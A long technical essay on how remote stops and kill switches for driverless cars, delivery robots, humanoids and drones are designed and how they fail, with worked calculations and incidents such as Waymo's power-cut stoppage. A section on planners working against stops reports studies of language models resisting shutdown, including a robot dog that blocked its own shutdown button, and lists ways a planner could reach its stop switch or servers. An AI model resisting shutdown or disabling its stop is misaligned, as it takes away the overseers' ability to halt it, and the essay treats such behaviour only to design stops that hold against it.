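The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, will apply from 20 January 2027, replacing a 2006 directive. It introduces requirements for autonomous mobile machinery, which can travel and work without constant interaction from an operator. This category probably includes pavement delivery robots, which do not appear among the vehicles covered by the new UN driving rules.

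Where relevant, such a machine must have a supervisory function that lets a remote supervisor receive information and give a few commands. The supervisor must be able to stop the machine, start it, or send it to a safe position and a safe state. The information must give a complete and accurate view of what the machine is doing and alert the supervisor to dangers that need intervention. The machine must not be able to operate unless the supervisory function is active.

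That last rule works like a stop on loss of signal. A robot that has lost its supervisor is not allowed to carry on, as a car might under the UN rules. But the regulation also allows remote commands only when the supervisor can see the machine's surroundings, directly or through cameras, and the machine's protective devices are working. This condition is sensible for starting a machine, but read literally, it would also block a remote stop when the cameras fail, which is one of the times a supervisor would most want one. Manufacturers can avoid the problem by making the machine stop by itself when its cameras fail.

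The regulation is also more flexible about lost links. The old directive required an automatic stop whenever a wireless machine did not receive correct signals. The new text, which Bastiaans and colleagues quote, requires that a communication failure not lead to a hazardous situation. A robot halfway across a road could therefore finish crossing before it stopped, if the manufacturer could show this was safer. However, the robot would need working planning software to finish crossing, which would make the shutdown somewhat less independent.

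None of these duties requires the supervisor's stop command to bypass the planning software, so a company could build it as an ordinary message to the robot's main computer. The machine's emergency stop has its own requirements.

### A robot that falls when it stops

A walking humanoid falls over when it loses power, as Ding and colleagues pointed out. Schneider Electric's *Definitions*, from the manual for an industrial motor drive, notes that a motor without power coasts to a stop only if no external force works against it. Gravity is such a force for a standing humanoid. A 65-kilogram robot whose centre of mass drops by 80 centimetres releases about 500 joules.

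Locking the joints, as a robot arm does, isn't enough. A rigid humanoid that was walking forward can still tip over its front foot. To stop without falling, it has to place a foot far enough ahead to absorb its momentum. In the simplest model of walking, that distance ahead of the centre of mass is:

distance = speed × √(height of the centre of mass ÷ gravitational acceleration)

For a robot walking at 1 metre per second with its centre of mass 70 centimetres above the floor, this comes to about 27 centimetres. The robot may therefore need to take another step after the stop command arrives, and software must choose where to place the foot. On a flat, empty factory floor, simple balance software can do this without cameras. On stairs or among boxes, it needs to detect what is underfoot, which may require the same cameras and software that the planner uses.

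The three stop categories have different consequences for an arm and a humanoid:

| Stop category | Robot arm | Walking humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| 0: cut power at once | Joint brakes engage, and the arm may leave its path | Falls unless something supports it |
| 1: stop, then cut power | Slows along its path, then loses power | Must kneel, sit or reach a support before the power goes |
| 2: stop, keep power on | Holds its position under monitoring | Keeps balancing, which needs working motors, sensors and software |

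Category 2 is the natural choice for a humanoid, but ISO 13850 rules it out for emergency stops. A standard written for a particular kind of machine takes precedence over ISO 13850 where the two differ, so a humanoid standard could make an exception. ISO began work in 2025 on one such standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that must actively balance. New ISO standards usually take about three years, so manufacturers are selling humanoids before there are agreed rules for stopping them.

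The handheld controller for Unitree's G1 humanoid can put the robot into a damping mode, in which its joints resist movement without holding their position, so the robot sinks to the ground. This doesn't require balance software to choose a foothold, but the robot may hit something on the way down. Agility Robotics announced in March 2025 that it had added a category 1 stop and a dedicated safety controller to Digit, its humanoid that works in warehouses.

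Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot regularly checks that a program outside the robot is still responding. If the program doesn't respond for a set time, Spot sits down and switches off its motors. Developers can also set a later deadline, at which Spot cuts motor power whether or not it has sat down.

Spot implements these deadlines in software, but a humanoid could have the second one in a separate timer that controls the motor supply. Its balance software would have a few seconds to bring it down gently, and the timer would then cut the power even if that software or the planner failed. With a 3-second timer, a humanoid walking at 1.5 metres per second could travel up to 4.5 metres before losing power. It might still fall, so people would have to stay at least that distance plus the robot's height away from it.

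## Can a stop be built that the planning software cannot affect?

Engineers can build a stop that the planning software cannot block. A relay in the motor's power supply works if it has its own receiver and battery and the brakes engage automatically when the power is cut. A stop that also leaves the machine in a sensible place is much harder to build, because finding such a place takes sensors and planning.

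### Four places for the command to enter

A driverless machine turns a plan into motion in stages. The planner chooses a path, a safety computer may check it, the brake and motor controllers carry it out, and the power supply drives the motors. A stop command can enter at any of these stages. The later it enters, the less the planning software can do to block the stop or help make it safe.

| Where the command enters | What the planner can still do | Quality of the stop |
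|---|---|---|
| Message to the planner | Miss, delay or misread the command, or carry it out badly | Best: can clear a junction or pull over |
| Separate safety computer | Corrupt any data the two share | Controlled braking, perhaps with steering |
| Brake or motor controller | Keep steering, or send conflicting commands | Firm braking, with no choice of place |
| Cut in power | Choose where the machine is when the power goes | Abrupt, and only as good as the brakes that engage without power |

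In 2019 DARPA, the US military's research agency, used the weakest kind of stop in a contest for robots exploring underground courses. It gave each team a 9-gram radio receiver with one output pin. DARPA's *Transponder and Emergency Stop Integration Guide* (2019) required each robot to keep checking that pin and to halt within 30 seconds of a stop signal. A team could connect the pin to a simple chip that halted the motors, but a robot could also comply by checking the pin in its main program.

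The receiver ran on the robot's own power and started up in the "normal operation" state. After a stop signal, the pin stayed in the stop state until someone pressed a reset button, the receiver briefly lost power, or a reset command arrived over a serial cable. A loose power wire could cancel a stop, and so could the robot's software if the team had connected that cable. This was tolerable because the stop was meant to keep robots still while staff collected them after a run. Teams also had to fit their own wireless stop and a stop on the robot itself, and the DARPA receiver's "normal" signal was never allowed to override either one.

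With a separate safety computer, the planning software cannot affect the decision to stop. A 2019 data sheet from AutonomouStuff, which supplied parts for driverless vehicles, describes such a controller. It receives a stop command from a handheld radio or a wired button and has two outputs, each driving the coil of a safety relay, so the vehicle still stops if the contacts of one relay weld shut. The controller can also report its state to the vehicle's main computer over a data cable. An integrator could connect only that cable and have the main computer halt the vehicle, but the stop would then depend on that computer.

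If the stop command goes straight to the brake controller, something still has to control the steering. If the planner does, it can steer the braking car into a pedestrian. If the wheels return to straight ahead, the car leaves its lane on a bend. A car braking as hard as a dry road allows stops from 50 kilometres per hour in about 12 metres. On a bend with a radius of 50 metres, it would drift about 1.4 metres sideways in that distance, enough to put part of it in the next lane. Holding the steering at its last angle works better on a steady bend, but works badly if the planner was swerving when the command arrived.

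The brake controller also needs a rule for conflicting commands. On Alice, the van that the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) entered in DARPA's 2005 desert race, any of the onboard computers could command the steering, throttle and brake controllers over a network. Murray, Burdick and colleagues (2005), in *DARPA Technical Paper*, explain that this let another computer take over if one failed. A faulty program on any of the computers could also send the brakes a command. If a remote stop had used the same network, the brake controller would have had to obey it and ignore all other commands until a person reset it.

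In an electric vehicle, the stop can act on the inverter, which converts the battery's current into the form the motor needs. *Method And System To Achieve Fully Redundant Fail-safe Switch Off Paths*, a patent application, describes an inverter with two switch-off paths. When a separate safety chip detects certain faults, it uses both paths to remove the motor's torque, and the inverter then stays disabled. A remote stop could trigger the same chip. But removing torque doesn't apply the brakes, so a car doing 50 kilometres per hour on a level road might coast for several hundred metres.

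Cutting the power has the same weakness unless something applies the brakes. On its earlier vehicle, Team Caltech (2003) mounted a gas spring alongside the electric brake actuator. The actuator worked the brake normally while it had power, and the spring applied the brake when a hard emergency stop cut that power. For Alice, the team planned an extra air cylinder that would fire on loss of power. Both designs store the energy for the stop in the brake, so stopping doesn't depend on the computers or the battery.

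### The radio stop in DARPA's races

DARPA held a desert race for driverless vehicles in 2005 and the Urban Challenge, on the streets of a disused air base, in 2007. Both events used a radio stop with two modes. A pause halted the vehicle until officials released it, and a disable ended its run. In 2007 the disable shut off the engine, so the team had to retrieve the vehicle.

Officials used both. Tom's Hardware's *Stanford's Stanley wins DARPA Grand Challenge 2005* (2005), a live report, records that they paused Stanford's car several times to keep it from running into the back of a rival, and disabled another entry after 5.9 miles because of software problems. They subtracted the paused time from each vehicle's total, according to the encyclopaedia article *DARPA Grand Challenge (2005)*. Officials therefore had no reason to avoid pausing a car out of fairness to its team.

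DARPA supplied the radio equipment, and each team had to make its vehicle respond to its signals. Caltech's vehicle, Alice, could enter the pause and disable modes through hardware. Its software could also trigger a pause, which the team used often while testing the planner. Letting software trigger a pause is safe as long as the software cannot clear a stop sent by radio. A simple circuit can guarantee this by placing the contacts for every stop in series, so the vehicle can move only when all the contacts are closed.

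Overbot, another early entry, had three emergency stop buttons, and its crew had to release all of them before they could drive it, even by hand. Its computers worked the throttle through an electromagnet. When the stop circuit cut the magnet's current, the computers kept running, but no command from them could open the throttle. A driver could still use the pedal.

Later contests required such wiring. IGVC, a competition for student-built ground vehicles, requires wireless stops that are "hardware based and not controlled through software" and work from at least 100 feet away. Judges hold the remote during the driving events. ELROB (2025), the rules for a European trial of outdoor robots, covers the wireless stop and the stop unit on the vehicle separately. Both sets of rules are stricter than the UN's rules for driverless cars about how the stop command reaches the vehicle, probably because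 a student robot can stop abruptly on a field without endangering anyone.

In 2007 a chase car followed each of the 11 vehicles, and its driver could send the radio commands. *The MIT – Cornell Collision and Why it Happened*, by Fletcher, Teller and colleagues, lists seven close calls and collisions in six hours of racing, several of which involved a pause.

In one incident, officials paused a vehicle called Knight Rider in the right-hand lane so that a faster one, Ben, could overtake. Ben's software had no provision for changing lanes at the start of a two-lane road when a stopped vehicle was in the lane Ben was heading for, so Ben began merging into Knight Rider. Officials paused Ben in time, but pausing a working vehicle had created a situation that another vehicle's planner could not handle.

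Another pause came too late to prevent a collision. MIT's car, Talos, was driving slowly around what its software had classified as a stationary object. The object was Caroline, another driverless car, which was moving slowly towards it. Talos's own planner ordered an emergency stop just before they touched, but Talos's momentum and Caroline's movement still made them collide. DARPA paused both cars afterwards. A supervisor a few car lengths away had a working stop button, but could not tell that the software had misclassified Caroline until there was almost no room left.

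Cornell's car was in the oncoming lane, passing a queue, when another vehicle turned towards it. Officials paused both and then released the other vehicle to drive past. They did the same when a third vehicle appeared. They could stop a car in the wrong lane because they could also stop oncoming traffic, which no operator on a public road can do. DARPA also had one chase car per vehicle, while Waymo's remote staff each have more than 40 cars.

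### A complex controller with a simple partner

Some engineers add a second, simpler controller that can override the first, a design called the Simplex architecture. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares it to a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. The first controller is more complex and does the driving because it drives better. The safety controller is simple enough for engineers to verify, and it takes over when the complex one is about to do something dangerous.

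The architecture has a monitor, a safety controller and a switch. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, a system that keeps fighter aircraft from flying into the ground. Its safety controller performs one predetermined manoeuvre, which is to roll the aircraft and pull up. Engineers can test this manoeuvre so thoroughly because the controller doesn't have to choose where the aircraft goes afterwards.

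The hardest part to design is the rule for switching. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the monitor must hand over while there is still room to brake:

latest switching distance = speed × takeover time + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate)

A vehicle travelling at 50 kilometres per hour needs about 20 metres to stop if the safety controller takes over after 0.3 seconds and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. On a wet road that allows only 4 metres per second squared, it needs about 28 metres. A monitor set for the dry road would assume too much grip in the rain and switch to the safety controller too late, so the vehicle might not stop in time even if the controller worked perfectly. A monitor set for the wet road would sometimes interrupt a planner that was about to brake in time.

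In this architecture, a remote stop is an extra input to the switch. When the command arrives, the switch hands control to the safety controller, whether or not the monitor has detected anything. This helps because a monitor can only check for the dangers its designers thought of. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes Simplex as the layer that protects learned controllers while they run. It takes the monitor's thresholds from failures seen in testing and its constraints from properties that engineers have verified. A person watching from outside may notice a problem that was not covered by the test failures or the verified properties.

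ASTM International, a standards body, applies the same idea to aircraft in its standard F3269, under the name run-time assurance. The developer surrounds an unproven "complex function" with parts that have been assured more rigorously. One part checks the incoming data, a safety monitor looks for breaches of the limits, and a switch can hand control to a recovery function, which on a drone might be an immediate landing. The developer can change or retrain the complex function without proving it again from scratch, as long as the surrounding parts can contain whatever it does.

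The safety controller may not need to be simple. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces verification in advance with a check during operation. Before each step, the system checks whether the safety controller would still have a sequence of commands that keeps the machine safe after the planner's proposed action. If so, the system stores that sequence and lets the planner act. Otherwise, it carries out the last sequence it stored. The researchers proved that this is safe within their model, and their simulated F-16s avoided collisions even though the neural networks controlling them sometimes issued unsafe commands.

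A stored stop is useful for remote shutdown because a checked stopping sequence is already in memory when the command arrives. The machine can follow it even if the planner and the backup have both just crashed. But the stored stop is only as safe as the sensor data used to check it. If the sensors missed a child on the pavement, the check can approve a path that hits the child. Even a sequence computed half a second ago takes no account of someone who has since stepped into the road.

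Simplex also has the diversity that a duplicate computer lacks, because its two controllers are different. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) lets the learned and trusted software cooperate in perceiving the surroundings, whereas an earlier variant passed only limited information, from the safe controller to the complex one. Cooperation should reduce unnecessary interventions. Sending the planner the safety controller's next action leaves a remote stop independent, but letting the planner's perception influence the safety controller gives a faulty planner a way to weaken the stop.

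Waymo's second computer, which stops the car if the main one fails, resembles the safety controller in this scheme. To make it part of an independent remote stop, Waymo would have to give it its own receiver and let it take over while the main computer was still issuing commands.

### What freedom from interference covers

The planning software and the stop often share a chip, because separate hardware costs money. ISO 26262, the standard for the functional safety of electronic systems in road vehicles, allows a shared chip if the developer can show freedom from interference, which the standard defines as a failure in one element being unable to spread to another and cause it to violate a safety requirement.

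The standard's guidance groups the ways a software failure can spread into three categories. A program can use up processor time, so that the stop runs late or not at all. It can overwrite the stop's memory, or it can lose, delay or corrupt the messages that the stop relies on. Engineers guard against these failures with a timer that detects a late program, hardware that prevents one program from writing to another's memory, and messages that carry a counter and a checksum. With all three in place, the stop program should keep working even if a planner running alongside it crashes or malfunctions.

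In ISO 26262, "independence" is stronger than freedom from interference because it also rules out failures with a common cause. If the planner and the stop share a chip that loses power, both fail even though neither interfered with the other. Such a design can have freedom from interference without being independent. A manufacturer's claim of freedom from interference therefore does not cover failures of both caused by a shared battery or clock, or by water or heat.

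Both terms also concern only failures, so neither covers a correctly working planner that takes a legitimate route out of radio range. Stopping the machine when it loses the signal handles that case, which memory protection cannot address.

### Why a better stop needs more of the planner

Suppose a remote operator wants to stop a driverless car in the middle lane of a motorway. The car can cut the torque and apply the brakes without any information about its surroundings. It has to detect the lane markings to stay in its lane as it slows. To reach the hard shoulder, it must also find a gap in the next lane, predict what the drivers there will do, and recognise whether the shoulder is clear. Stopping on the shoulder therefore requires most of the driving system's functions.

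Pulling over takes more time than braking hard, as well as more information. Braking hard from 100 kilometres per hour takes about 3.5 seconds and 48 metres. A pull-over that takes 15 seconds at an average of 80 kilometres per hour covers more than 300 metres, and the car must perceive and steer correctly the whole way. The main danger of braking hard, however, begins once the car has stopped in a live lane.

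An engineer could make the pull-over independent by installing a second driving system, with its own cameras, computer and software written by different people. This would be a Simplex design, but with a safety controller nearly as complicated as the controller it backs up. It would be expensive, and it would lose the advantage of a simple safety controller, which is that it is easier to verify. The two systems might well also have the same gaps if both teams learned from the same kinds of driving data.

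Braking within the lane is a useful compromise. A safety computer with its own camera can follow lane markings for a few seconds, switch on the hazard lights and brake firmly, without making any decisions about other traffic. On a city street at 30 kilometres per hour, this is close to the best stop available. On a motorway, it keeps the car aligned with the lane but leaves it stopped in a dangerous place. If snow hides the markings, it is no better than braking without a camera.

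The choice is easiest for slow, light machines. A delivery robot on a pavement gains little from a planned stop, so its makers have little excuse for routing the stop through the planner. The choice is hardest for fast cars in traffic, aircraft over crowds and humanoids.

### A planned stop first, then a blunt one

One solution is to combine a stop controlled by the planner with a forced stop that doesn't depend on it. The stop command goes to the planner and a separate timer at the same moment. The planner has a fixed time to bring the machine to a controlled stop. If the machine is still moving when the time runs out, the timer removes the torque and applies the brakes. Category 1 stops on factory robots and Spot's shutdown follow this pattern. The forced stop is independent only if the planner cannot extend the deadline and the timer measures speed with its own sensor, since a faulty planner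 might report that the machine has stopped when it hasn't.

This works well when the planner is working properly, because the machine pulls over and the blunt stage never acts. It also works when the planner has frozen, but slowly. Suppose a car's controllers keep it at 50 kilometres per hour after the planning computer hangs. With a 10-second deadline, the car travels 139 metres before the brakes come on and another 12 while it stops, a total of 151 metres without a working planner.

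A falling speed limit shortens the distance the frozen car travels before it stops. The timer gives the planner 1 second to begin slowing, then lowers the permitted speed steadily to zero over the remaining 9 seconds, and brakes at once if the car exceeds it. The frozen car breaks the limit after 1 second and stops within about 26 metres. A working planner only has to slow the car gently, at 1.5 metres per second squared, and can use up to about 76 metres to find a place to stop. The timer can enforce the limit using only the speed it already measures.

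The falling limit caps the car's speed but leaves steering to the planner, which can slow exactly as required and still steer across a cycle lane. If the time runs out during a lane change, the car stops across two lanes, which is worse than stopping in either. A designer could let the timer wait an extra second or two if a separate sensor shows the car crossing a lane marking. Each such exception makes the timer more complicated and gives the planner another way to postpone the stop, so there should be very few.

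A longer deadline gives a working planner a better chance of stopping the car safely, but it also gives a faulty one more time to do harm. The right length therefore depends on why operators usually press the button. If most stops are precautionary, such as for a fire ahead or a passenger who feels ill, a deadline of 10 or 20 seconds makes sense. If operators press it mainly because the car is driving dangerously, the planner should get almost no time. Companies have records of why operators pressed the button and could use them to set the deadline.

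The operator often knows which case it is, so it helps to have a second command that triggers the blunt stage immediately. DARPA's officials had this choice between pause and disable, although the pause didn't escalate by itself. *Development of a Multi-Level Emergency Stop System for Unmanned Vehicles*, a Virginia Tech thesis, describes a handheld transmitter with three switches that operate contacts in a receiver on the vehicle. The user decides what each level does, so the lowest might signal the planner to stop and the highest might cut the ignition.

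Three levels suit an engineer testing a familiar vehicle, but someone who has just seen a car heading for a child has no time to choose between them. One prominent control that starts the two-stage stop, with a harder press for the blunt stage, would be easier to use correctly. The timer would still cover the case where the link drops after the first command.

The two-stage stop therefore limits how long the machine keeps moving, and the planner cannot change that limit. It does not protect against what a faulty planner does within that time. Even one second of planned stopping is too long when a person is lying under the car, as in the Cruise collision.

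### Can a planner work against a stop?

A restart is the simplest way for a stop to be cancelled. Computers that run unattended often reboot themselves after a crash, and a planner that starts up in its normal mode will begin driving again unless something else has kept a record that a person stopped it. The two haul trucks that moved off in Western Australia show how dangerous an unexpected restart can be. A latch outside the planning computer can prevent this, such as a relay that switches off and stays off until a person resets it. DARPA's underground robots had a latch, but a drop of a few volts could clear it.

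Ordinary control software can also make a vehicle surge forward when a pause ends. *Development of an Automotive Ground Vehicle Platform for Autonomous Urban Operations* (2008) describes a Ford hybrid, converted by Virginia Tech for the Urban Challenge, that regulated its speed with a PI controller. This common type of controller responds to both the current gap between desired and actual speed and the sum of past gaps. If a stop holds the brakes and the controller receives no signal of it, the sum keeps growing, and the controller applies a burst of throttle when the brakes are released. Engineers have to remember to prevent this by freezing or clearing the sum during a stop.

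Planning software can also be designed to get past whatever is holding the vehicle up. MIT built Talos to avoid getting stuck, so its behaviour became increasingly permissive when it made no progress for a long time. After 10 seconds behind a stationary vehicle, if the race rules allowed, the software relaxed its lane constraint, checked for oncoming traffic and planned a path around the obstacle. Alice had a supervisory program that looked for faults and tried to correct them. Its designers anticipated, for example, that the vehicle might push against a barbed-wire fence that its sensors couldn't see.

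To the planning software, a brake applied by someone else looks much like a fence blocking the vehicle, since the throttle is open and the vehicle isn't moving. A recovery routine might respond by opening the throttle further, or by backing up and trying again. It would do this without any goal of avoiding the stop, because it was designed for a different situation. A stop that only applies the brakes would then have to work against the engine, so it should also cut the torque. It should tell the planner that the vehicle has been stopped, so that the recovery routine is suspended, but it must work even if the planner doesn't read the message.

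The AI safety and philosophy literature on off-switches raises a more general worry. A system that chooses its actions to achieve a goal will usually achieve less of it after being switched off. If the system can foresee the switch and influence whether anyone uses it, actions that keep it running will tend to score better. This applies as much to delivering parcels as to more ambitious goals. The system must either be able to predict a stop or have been rewarded in training for avoiding stops, even if it can't predict them. It doesn't need a survival instinct or any feeling about being stopped.

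A company might train a delivery robot's planner to maximise completed trips. On one route, with full radio coverage, operators stop 2 trips in 100. Another route runs through underpasses where the signal fails, so operators stop only 1 in 100. If nothing else differs, the second route completes 99% of trips instead of 98%, and training will favour it. The planner then avoids the stop even though it does not represent a stop button. If the robot halts whenever it loses the signal, the preference reverses, because the underpasses now end trips.

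Leaving stopped trips out of the planner's score also helps, because the planner then gains nothing by avoiding a stop, much as DARPA's teams lost nothing when officials subtracted the paused time. Another proposal in the off-switch literature is to keep the system uncertain about what people want, so that being stopped gives it useful information about its own mistakes. Its incentive to accept a stop weakens as it becomes more certain, or if it estimates that the operator's judgement is poor. Both proposals depend on training working as intended, so neither can replace a stop that works when training has gone wrong.

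Most driving planners today plan only seconds ahead and can't reason about operators, so they are unlikely to avoid a shutdown deliberately. A language model controlling a robot, however, can read a button's label and infer what the button does. Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes a test in which a model controlled a robot dog patrolling a room that contained a shutdown button. In 3 of 10 trials on the physical robot and 52 of 100 in simulation, the model saw a person press the button and acted to prevent the shutdown. Explicit instructions to allow the shutdown made this less common but did not eliminate it in simulation.

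Three in ten trials is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the physical result shows that the behaviour can happen but gives little indication of how often. The researchers also set up the demonstration to look for resistance, and the button took effect through software, at the robot's next action. The stop was therefore close to the first of the four entry points, where the planner has the most influence. The test provides no evidence that a model could have kept the dog walking after a relay had cut its motor power.

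Researchers disagree about why models resist shutdown. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined how Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model that Google has since replaced, behaved in one of Palisade's earlier software-only tests. The model had misjudged which of its instructions took priority, and it stopped resisting once the prompt stated that complying with shutdown came before the task. Schlatter et al. (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, found large differences between models. Some interfered with the shutdown up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. Models were also less likely to obey that instruction when it was in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), where a robot's maker would probably put it.

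The two findings are compatible, since DeepMind analysed one model and gave it an explicit order of priority. The cause matters less for designing a stop than for theories of AI, because a robot that keeps walking after misunderstanding its priorities is as dangerous as one that does so to protect itself. If compliance depends on the wording of an instruction and varies from model to model, an operator can't rely on it, especially when the company may change the model in the next update.

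The planner can still affect a hardware stop by acting on the world around it. It might take the robot somewhere that an abrupt stop would be dangerous, such as a staircase, making an operator hesitate to press the button. A robot with hands can reach a switch or a battery lead on its own body. A language model with access to the company's network might reach the server that sends the stop, or the update system that loads new software onto the safety computer. Designers can block many of these routes by putting the relay and its wiring in a locked enclosure, requiring a physical connection to change the safety computer's software, and giving the planner no account on the operator's systems. To keep the robot away from places where stopping is dangerous, something other than the planner has to enforce a limit on where it may go.

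## How do remote stops fail?

A remote stop can fail even when the planning software doesn't interfere with it. The operator may notice the danger too late, or the command may never arrive. A single event may disable the planner and the stop together. A stop can also work as designed but leave a car blocking an ambulance, or an unauthorized person can trigger it.

### Nobody decides in time

At city speeds, a car usually covers more ground before its brakes come on than afterwards. The total distance is:

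stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate)

Suppose an operator's screen shows the road a quarter of a second late and the operator takes 1.5 seconds to react. The command then takes 0.75 seconds to pass through the company's servers, cross the network and apply the brakes. In those 2.5 seconds, a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels about 35 metres. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, the gentle rate that EU rules aim for in a planned stop, takes another 24 metres.

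| Speed | Braking distance | Total with a 2.5-second delay | Total with a 10-second delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 km/h (delivery robot) | 2 m | 13 m | 44 m |
| 50 km/h | 24 m | 59 m | 163 m |
| 100 km/h | 96 m | 166 m | 374 m |

At 50 kilometres per hour, removing one second of delay shortens the stopping distance by 14 metres, while braking twice as hard shortens it by 12. Even a quick operator can't prevent a collision that is two seconds away. A remote stop is more useful against a fault that lasts longer, such as a car driving slowly down the wrong side of a road.

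The network usually accounts for little of the delay. A working 4G or 5G connection typically carries a short message in under a tenth of a second, during which the car moves about 1.4 metres. But it can take a second or more when a mast is overloaded or the car's modem is switching masts, so designers should plan for the slowest deliveries rather than the average.

Human reaction times vary far more than network delays. A driver who is already watching the road typically takes a little over a second to brake for something unexpected. A remote operator who has just opened a camera feed must first work out where the car is and what surrounds it, which can take several seconds. Waymo has more than 40 cars per remote assistant, so most of the cars have nobody watching them. If one person looked at 40 feeds in turn for two seconds each, a problem would go unseen for about 40 seconds on average,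 and a car at 50 kilometres per hour would travel more than half a kilometre in that time.

Staff respond slowest when many cars need help at once. In one case during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo took almost an hour to respond to the city, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. Waymo blamed a surge in requests from its own cars, which also slowed its hotline for emergency services.

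A queue like this grows quickly. Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty across its whole fleet in early 2026. If each request took 30 seconds, they could answer 140 a minute. If 200 arrived each minute, the queue would grow by 60 a minute, and after ten minutes a new request would wait more than four minutes. A firefighter who needs a car to stop should therefore reach staff who don't also handle requests from the cars. Waymo told the city's supervisors that it had since given its hotline dispatchers more training and set up a way to prioritize urgent problems.

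### The signal is lost

If the connection drops, a car that relies on a stop message keeps driving, while a car that stops on loss of signal halts even if nothing else is wrong.

A fleet of 2,000 cars that each run 15 hours a day would drive a total of 30,000 hours a day. If each car lost its connection once every 100 hours and stopped when it did, the fleet would make 300 unwanted stops a day. Each car would stop this way only about once a week, but if every stop lasted five minutes, cars would be stationary in the city's roads for a combined 25 hours each day.

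Those 300 stops protect against a stop command that doesn't arrive. If each dropout lasts 30 seconds, a car is offline for 30 seconds in every 100 hours, or one twelve-thousandth of the time. Suppose the planning software fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours and an operator tries to stop the car each time. The fleet would then need three remote stops a day, and about one every 11 years would fail to reach its car. On these figures, the company would accept 1.2 million unwanted stops for each missed stop it prevented.

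That calculation treats dropouts and dangerous failures as unrelated, which is doubtful because crowds, tunnels and power cuts make driving harder and also weaken the network. If 1 in 100 dangerous failures happened while the car was offline, the fleet would miss a stop about every 33 days. There would then be 10,000 unwanted stops for each missed stop prevented. That might be acceptable on quiet streets, where an unwanted stop causes a few minutes' delay, but probably not on a motorway, where it can cause a crash.

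A second mobile network makes the choice easier. If two networks failed independently, a car would lose both at the same time about once every 600,000 hours. The fleet would then make one unwanted stop every 20 days instead of 300 a day. Real networks share masts, cables and mains electricity, so the benefit would be smaller, especially in a power cut.

A car that loses its signal can also wait before stopping. If nine dropouts in ten last less than 10 seconds, a 10-second wait cuts the fleet's unwanted stops from 300 a day to 30. At 50 kilometres per hour, the car covers 139 metres in that time, and nobody can stop it remotely. If it brakes at 2 metres per second squared to 20 kilometres per hour as soon as the signal disappears, it covers about 73 metres.

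Stop on loss of signal can also fail dangerously if the "keep going" signal continues when it shouldn't. An operator can send that signal to one robot by holding down a button, but someone supervising 40 cars needs software to send it. The software may keep sending it after the operator's screen has frozen or the operator has left the room. The company can require staff to confirm regularly that they are present and that their consoles work, but this causes more unwanted stops when someone forgets.

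With either design, the car should report when it receives a stop command and again when it has stopped. The kill switch that failed at Goodwood had a one-way link, so its crew received neither report.

### The planner and the stop fail together

If the planning software fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours and the stop fails once in 1,000 attempts, multiplying the two gives one double failure in 10 million hours. The fleet of 2,000 cars drives about 11 million hours a year, so it would have roughly one double failure a year.

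Now suppose that 5% of the planner's dangerous failures also disable the stop:

joint failure rate = planner failure rate × (shared fraction + remaining fraction × chance that the stop fails)

joint failure rate = 1/10,000 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001) ≈ 1 in 196,000 hours

This is about fifty times worse, and the fleet would have 56 double failures a year. Making the stop ten times more reliable would prevent only one of them, while halving the shared causes would prevent 27.

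The same 5% made drone escapes only about six times as frequent, because EASA assumes the stop fails once in 100 attempts. Shared causes matter more when the stop is more reliable. If a stop fails once in 1,000 attempts, the joint failure rate stays within twice the product of the two separate failure rates only if no more than about 1 in 1,000 planner failures also disable the stop. A company can waste most of what it spends on a reliable receiver by connecting it to the planning computer's modem.

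An event outside the car can disrupt both the car and the people who might need to stop it. San Francisco's power cut left Waymo's cars facing dark traffic lights and overloaded the people who would have had to help or stop them. Inspecting a car's wiring would not reveal this connection.

A stop may also have failed long before anyone needs it. For a part that breaks without any sign, the average chance that it is already broken is:

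chance of being broken ≈ failure rate × time between tests ÷ 2

If the stop's receiver breaks once in 10,000 hours and staff test it after each 15-hour day, the chance that it is broken when needed is 0.075%, just under the 1 in 1,000 assumed above. If they test it only after every 30 such days, the chance rises to about 2.2%, or 1 in 44. Frequent testing is one of the cheapest ways to improve a stop, provided the test covers the whole stop chain. A test that ended when the receiver got the message would miss a relay with welded contacts or a failure like the delayed break-up on Starship's first flight.

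### The stop works and does harm

Robotaxis have blocked city streets in large numbers at least three times since December 2025. Most of the cars stopped without an order, so these events mainly show how much trouble stationary cars can cause.

| Stoppage | Why the cars stopped | Did someone order it? |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, 20 December 2025 | Waiting for a person to confirm that they could cross | No |
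| San Francisco, later the same day | Waymo told its fleet to pull over and park | Yes |
| Wuhan, 31 March 2026 | Probably a lost link to the company's servers | No report of an order |
| San Francisco, 4 July 2026 | Heavy traffic, flat batteries and perhaps lost phone coverage | No report of an order |

#### San Francisco's power cut

Fortune (2025) reported that a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses. Traffic lights went dark, and some Waymo cars stopped in the middle of junctions, so other drivers had to swerve around them.

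Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant that it is safe to cross, and wait until someone answers. The answer works like a "keep going" signal for one junction. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal, answers slowed, and some cars stayed where they were.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that count as needing outside help under the regulator's definition. Ordinary traffic may have caused some of these stops. In more than 96% of cases, the car later drove on by itself. In the others, staff or emergency workers had to retrieve it by hand. SFCTA reports over 1,500 stalled cars, but that figure is probably a count of stops, since only 829 cars were in the area.

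Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m., nearly an hour after the requests surged. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company then directed its cars to pull over and park so that it could return them to its depots in waves. The order went through the driving software, which had to find each car a place to park.

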